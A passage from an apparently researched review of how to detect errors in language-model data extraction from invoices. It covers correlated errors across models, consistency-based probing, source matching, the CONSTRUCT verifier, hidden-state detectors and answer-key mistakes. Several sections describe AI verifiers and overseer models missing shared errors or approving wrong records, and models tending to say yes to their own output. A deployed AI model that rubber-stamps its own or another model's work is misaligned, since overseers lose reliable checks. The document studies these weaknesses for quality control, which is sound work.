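The 9.6% figure is encouraging for a company that wants a second model to read its invoices, but most other studies are less so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, even after accounting for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

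Most of the 2026 results suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, the leading models were more accurate than open ones, but their errors were more strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

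*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows how little extra answers can add. It tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of answers from two different models 0.591. If n answers have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

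- n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. With different models, the number can never exceed 1/0.591, or about 1.7, however many take part.

Some of the correlation may have nothing to do with the models. If the answer key is wrong, two perfect models will appear to make the same error. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors, which can raise the correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1–0.3 for people. But two forecasters who both give 60% to an event that doesn't happen have the same error, even if 60% was a reasonable forecast.

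Two wrong models are also more likely to give the same answer when a question has only three wrong options than when it is a trivia question with countless wrong answers. This may partly explain why Tan and colleagues found so little overlap. However, open-ended questions also make it harder to be right by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model was wrong on some open-ended questions, which almost never happened with multiple choice. Most fields on an invoice are open-ended, and two models reading the same scan also work from the same smudges and ambiguous dates.

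The closest evidence for linked fields comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested pairs of opposite claims. A coherent error here means accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. When two models both accepted a false claim in their yes-or-no answers, both also rejected the true one in at most 5% of those cases. For probes on the models' internal activity, the share was 23–73% on three of the four datasets. Probes trained on only one claim of each pair didn't learn to make the two verdicts consistent, so contradictions revealed 20–98% of their shared errors.

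Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, this share was slightly higher for models from different families. Part of the overlap is coincidence, because two models that each accept 23% of false claims will both accept about 5% even if their errors are independent. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

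### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found some evidence against choosing the model that contradicts itself least. They measured how consistent ten models' judgements were with the models' own earlier output. In one of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it in a separate query. Choosing any other option counts as inconsistent. A score of 0 corresponds to chance and 1 to perfect consistency.

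The researchers compared these scores with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, such as triage, they measured how often the model repeated the mistakes. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on ordinary medical questions. The estimated coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so a model whose consistency score is 0.1 higher has about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

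The evidence for this relationship is weak. After accounting for correlations between results for the same model or concept, the p-value is 0.036 and the coefficient could plausibly be between 0.07 and 2.16. With only ten models, even this range is probably too narrow. The relationship also becomes much weaker without one of the 12 tests, in which the model judges a correct answer it gave with an incomplete explanation. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. A model with this tendency would approve its own output more often and might also overlook a missing safety warning.

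Within a single model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model did not make the most mistakes on the concepts where it was most consistent. The study therefore gives no reason to distrust a particular record because its fields agree, but it does give reason to avoid choosing a model for its consistency alone or relying on a model's approval of its own record.

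### Other features that satisfy the same rules

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find out what a language model knows. A method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) adds "yes" and then "no" to the same question and trains a probe on the model's internal activity, without any correct answers. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "yes" and "no" versions are true, training minimises

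- (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 50% to both. The inventors hoped that truth would be one of the few features with this property.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no feature of a question, some probe gives the formula its lowest possible value, zero. Suppose the feature is "the question contains the letter z", and the probe returns p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with a z, and the reverse for all others. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the formula gives zero. The probe satisfies the condition perfectly, even though its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

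This also happened in practice. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes to classify each review as positive or negative. Many of the CCS probes learned to detect which word had been added, and their accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

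The proof applies fairly directly to invoices. The amounts on a quotation, a purchase order or last month's invoice also add up, so the sum rule can't show that a record describes the right document. The experiments apply less well, because a CCS probe has only consistency to guide it, whereas a model that extracts an invoice is meant to copy what is on the page. The risk of consistent but wrong records is greater in training and automatic repair, where consistency itself becomes the target.

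Researchers have tried to fix CCS in several ways. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar internal activity and adjusts each group to remove prominent features other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a different method, which reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. This result shows that methods without labels can work well when truth is the most prominent feature, but it doesn't answer the objection when another feature is more prominent.

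In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of newer methods on such cases. In one dataset, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most picked up the statements' political leaning instead. Combining several predictors helped only partly.

A few correct answers can help select the right feature. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 labelled examples were enough to reach about 90% of the AUROC that a simple detector achieved with all the data, at least for GPT-2, a small, old model. On misconceptions, detectors of this kind did much better than semantic entropy, which suggests that a model's internal activity can reveal an error even when its answers don't. But detectors trained on one dataset did little better than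 chance on others, so a company would probably need labelled examples from its own invoices.

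## Error detectors that look beyond the record

Catching a coherent error requires evidence from outside the record. The most obvious evidence is the document, which a program can search or a language model can reread. The model's internal activity while it writes the record can also reveal an error.

### Searching the document for each value

The method that needs the least computation is source matching, in which a program searches the document's text for each value in the record. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a version that their company, FlowX.AI, uses. The program searches for the exact value, for a similar one in case the format differs, and for the value near a label such as "Total:". It doesn't use a language model, so an invented value can't pass just because it sounds plausible. Hemmer and colleagues' filter for receipts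 used only the exact search.

Source matching catches some errors that satisfy every rule. In the earlier record, for example, the model calculated the tax and the total from a misread net amount. The amounts add up, but none of them appears on the page.

The method fails when a value is in the document but belongs to another field. On the two-page invoice, for example, the wrong but consistent amounts of 1,000, 200 and 1,200 are all in the document, because 1,200 is the net amount on the second page. Răduță and colleagues give a value a lower score if it isn't next to the right label, which helps only if the labels on the two pages differ.

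Here is what one would expect for several coherent errors, compared with a language model that rereads the document:

| Coherent error | Source matching | Rereading by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts calculated from a misread net amount | catches it | probably catches it |
| Made-up invoice number | catches it | probably catches it |
| Amounts from the wrong page | usually misses it | may catch it |
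| Wrong date format | misses it | may make the same assumption |
| Mistaken belief about the tax rate | flags right and wrong values alike | may share the belief |

In the last case, the invoice shows only the total, so even the correct net amount and tax aren't on the page. Source matching also depends on the software that turned the scan into text. If that software read 240 as 204 and the model copied it, the wrong value matches the text.

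### A language model as verifier

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, present CONSTRUCT, which uses a language model to score another model's records, or its own. This verifier receives the original request with the document, the schema and the record. Five calls run in parallel, with three types of prompt:

1. One call argues why the record might be wrong and then rates the whole record.
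2. Two calls rate every field, one with a number from 0 to 100 and the other with a choice of five ratings from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
3. Two calls list the fields that seem wrong and then rate the whole record. Each listed field gets a score of 0.1 and every other field 0.9.

The software converts all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A field's final score is the plain average of its four scores from the second and third types of call. For the whole record, the software first combines the field scores from each call of the second type by a harmonic average. For n fields with scores S₁ to Sₙ, this is

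- record score = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

If five invoice fields score 0.95 and the sixth scores 0.05, their ordinary mean is 0.80 but their harmonic mean is 0.24. A single bad field lowers the harmonic mean sharply, which suits the task because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. This gives each of the five calls a score for the whole record, and the final score is the ordinary mean of those five scores.

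The paper's first example is a sentence about a payment of $1,530.00 for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The record gives the date as February 31 and the amount as 1,530.50. CONSTRUCT scores the date at 0.03, the amount at 0.16 and the whole record at 0.18. A simple calendar rule would have caught the date error with almost no computation, but no rule within the record could have caught the wrong amount, because the only other fields are the vendor, the date and the currency.

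A verifier can also detect a value that appears in the source but is in the wrong field. In one test sentence, a company called Crestview "could sell its stake in us", and GPT-4.1 mini returned "us" as a location. Source matching would not flag this error because the word is in the sentence. The verifier, also GPT-4.1 mini, identified "us" as a pronoun and scored the field at 0.19.

### How well verifiers work

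Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on financial text, messages containing personal data, insurance claims and small data tables. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the records, and GPT-4.1 mini checked them all. CONSTRUCT detected wrong records with a higher AUROC than a single judge (one call that rates the whole record) for every model and dataset. It also beat token probabilities for the three models for which they were available. A separate judge for each field was better at finding the wrong fields than one judge rating all of them, and CONSTRUCT was better than both. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls lowered the AUROC by 3–6%, while adding more calls raised it by less than 1%. In an earlier company article, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) reported a 25% advantage over the alternatives in precision and recall.

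CONSTRUCT's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Goh and Mueller worked for Cleanlab, which offers the method. The competing judges also used a general-purpose prompt that covered creativity and depth as well as accuracy, whereas CONSTRUCT's prompts focus on errors, so part of its lead may come from better instructions. The insurance dataset is also tiny, with 30 claims listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. GPT-5 got 9 of them fully right.

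Goh and Mueller suggest that people might need to review only 1–5% of cases, but in their own benchmark, GPT-5 made at least one mistake in 24–70% of records, depending on the dataset. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewing 5% of the records would find at most about a fifth of the wrong ones.

Other experiments show that verifiers can accept many errors. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a test at the software company Box in which a grading model checked and corrected details extracted from contracts. The grader raised the share of values that matched the answer key from 73.3% to 80.5%. But it agreed with the extracted value in 86.3% of cases, so in at least 13% of cases it accepted a value that the key counts as wrong. That is nearly half of the extraction errors.

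*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test of whether a language model could find deliberate errors in a table of details from ten sources. The researchers swapped two columns and some rows, and the model missed all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers in support. The cells held real values in the wrong place, and missing this kind of error is also the main weakness of source matching.

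CONSTRUCT needs no labelled data, but each of its five calls processes the whole document, so it costs about as much as having the verifier model read the invoice five more times. Using a separate judge for each field costs far more on large schemas. One company hit its provider's usage limits when it tried this with more than 50 fields.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

Goh and Mueller found serious errors in the answer key of every public benchmark for structured output that they examined. In one, the key lists the date of an examination as somebody's date of birth. In another, the end date of a lease is "five years". In a third example, a lease has a stated term of five years starting on 1 January 2009, but the key gives its end date as 31 December 2014 instead of 31 December 2013, the date on the registration certificate. A rule linking the start, length and end of the lease would have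 flagged this error. Goh and Mueller don't give error rates, so it is unclear how common such mistakes are.

The effect on measured precision depends on where the mistakes are. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 fields wrong, and a detector flags 80 fields, of which 60 are wrong:

| Mistakes in the answer key | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong for 50 correct fields without a flag | 75% | 40% |
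| Same wrong value as the model in 10 flagged fields | 63% | 56% |
| Wrong for 10 correct fields with a flag | 88% | 64% |

Measured precision will therefore be too low if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes as the model, and too high if ambiguous passages confuse both the annotators and the detector. Han and Jalagam also found mistakes in their contract key when they read their model's reasoning, so some of the "errors" the grader accepted may have been correct.

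Goh and Mueller corrected two existing datasets and created two new ones for their own benchmark. They used Cleanlab's software to help check the answer keys (Goh and Mueller, 2025, *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*). If that software tends to overlook the same mistakes as CONSTRUCT, some will remain in the answer keys, and CONSTRUCT will be scored as correct for accepting them.

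### Signals inside the model

The simplest internal signal is the probability a model gives to its own words. According to *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), this signal detects errors only moderately well on DocILE, an invoice benchmark with 55 fields, where leading models get 26% of the fields wrong. Its AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.692 for asking the model how confident it was. One reason for the modest scores is that a model that copies a recognition error from the page is confident in the wrong value.

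Hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the model calculates for each token, contain much more information. Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Deep Dive*, use them in a system called ReDD, which builds database tables from documents in order to answer a question. Its error detector works as follows:

1. For each extracted value, the software takes the average and the maximum of the hidden states over the value's tokens, separately for each layer.
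2. A small classifier for each layer, trained on labelled examples, estimates the probability that the value is wrong.
3. The software uses further labelled examples to learn which patterns of estimates across the layers are reliable. It then accepts enough of these patterns to cover a chosen share of the examples, 1 − α.
4. It flags a new value unless the pattern clearly indicates that the value is right.

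A refined version also uses disagreement between the layers as a warning sign. Chao and colleagues set α to 15% by default, which they say guarantees that the detector will flag an error with at least 85% probability. The guarantee assumes that new values resemble the labelled ones, so it may fail when a supplier changes its invoice layout.

The argument also seems to have a gap. The proof counts only the errors among the labelled examples, but the formula for choosing the patterns counts all the examples. If 94% of values are right, a detector that never flags anything classifies 94% of them correctly but finds no errors, so covering 85% of all examples doesn't guarantee a recall of 85%.

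In practice, the detector came close to its target. Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *Relational Deep Dive*, compared it with two other signals on five collections of documents. They report accuracy before and after correction, and if people corrected every flagged error, these figures imply the following recall:

| Signal | Recall for wrong values | Correct values flagged |
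|---|---|---|
| Agreement across repeated samples | 4–15% | 4.9–7.5% |
| The model's stated confidence | 21–29% | 5.1–8.1% |
| Hidden states, refined version | 82–89% | 4.5–7.2% |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours ReDD because the other two signals used a fixed threshold and no labelled examples. ReDD used 50 labelled examples for training and 150 for calibration, and needed a new set for every question. Using a committee of stronger language models instead of people to label the training examples changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point.

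The paper's abstract says that ReDD reduces errors from up to 30% to below 1%. However, the 30% refers to table rows with an error, and 1.0–2.1% of individual values were still wrong at the default setting. Getting below 1% takes more human work. On one collection, people had to review 9.2% of the data to reach 97.5% accuracy, and 31% to reach 99.8%. Chao and colleagues put the correction time at about 20 minutes per question. This seems short, since tables in that collection average 1,733 rows, and a tenth of that is 173 rows.

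The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with most commercial models. The method could catch a coherent error if the model's internal activity differs when it guesses an invoice number or takes an amount from the wrong page. It is less likely to help when the model is highly confident in the wrong tax rate, although Tan, Sun and colleagues' probes did detect many repeated errors, especially with a second model.

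### Rules and detectors on the same records

None of these studies compares its detector with written rules on the same records. The closest evidence comes from the bank OCBC, where rules added little to the other signals, but few of its fields had rules linking them. It is still unknown how many errors one approach would catch and the other would miss.

Individual examples suggest that these detectors and cross-field checks complement each other. In one of Goh and Mueller's tasks, a model describes the columns of a data table and is told that text columns have no maximum. GPT-4.1 mini classified a column as text but gave it a maximum. CONSTRUCT detected this error with its five calls, but a one-line rule linking the two fields would have caught it with almost no computation.

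Rules can also catch errors that are hard to check against the document. Han and Jalagam describe a contract that ends 50 days after 2 February 2024. They present their model's answer of 24 March as correct, but the right date is 23 March because 2024 was a leap year. Source matching can't help if the contract never states the end date, and a verifier might repeat the miscalculation. A program that adds 50 days to the start date would find the contradiction if the record includes the start date and the duration.

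Comparing rules directly with CONSTRUCT should be fairly easy, because Goh and Mueller have published their data and code. A researcher could write rules for the linked fields, then count the errors that each method catches alone, that both catch and that both miss.

### Deciding what to review first

Răduță and colleagues combine several signals into one confidence score for each field. An amount scores higher if it appears in the document, is next to the right label, has a valid format and falls in a plausible range. The system also checks sums and the order of dates, and sends poorly supported records to a person. The article's case study is only illustrative, so it doesn't show how well the combination works.

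It also states that the share of errors that escape both checks is the product of the shares that each check misses. This holds only if the two checks miss errors independently. If a rule misses 60% of wrong records and a verifier misses 50%, 30% would escape both under independence, but without it the share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

With a labelled sample, a company can estimate how likely an error is for each combination of signals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invoice records are wrong. As in the earlier example, the rule flags 40% of the wrong records and 2.5% of the correct ones. The verifier gives a low score to 50% of the wrong records and 10% of the correct ones. If the two signals are independent among wrong records and among correct ones, the result is:

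| Rule | Verifier's score | Records | Wrong records | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | low | 42 | 40 | 95% |
| Broken | high | 58 | 40 | 69% |
| Satisfied | low | 138 | 60 | 43% |
| Satisfied | high | 762 | 60 | 8% |

A reviewer with time for 100 records should review the first two groups, which contain 80 of the 200 wrong records. Reviewing the third group as well means reading another 138 records to find 60 more wrong records. If the rule and the verifier tend to miss the same errors, the last group could contain up to 100 wrong records instead of 60.

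The best order depends on the documents. If many suppliers make mistakes in their sums, a broken rule is weaker evidence, and a low score from the verifier might deserve attention first. The amount at stake also matters. An invoice for 50,000 with an 8% chance of an error is probably more worth checking than an invoice for 20 with a 95% chance.
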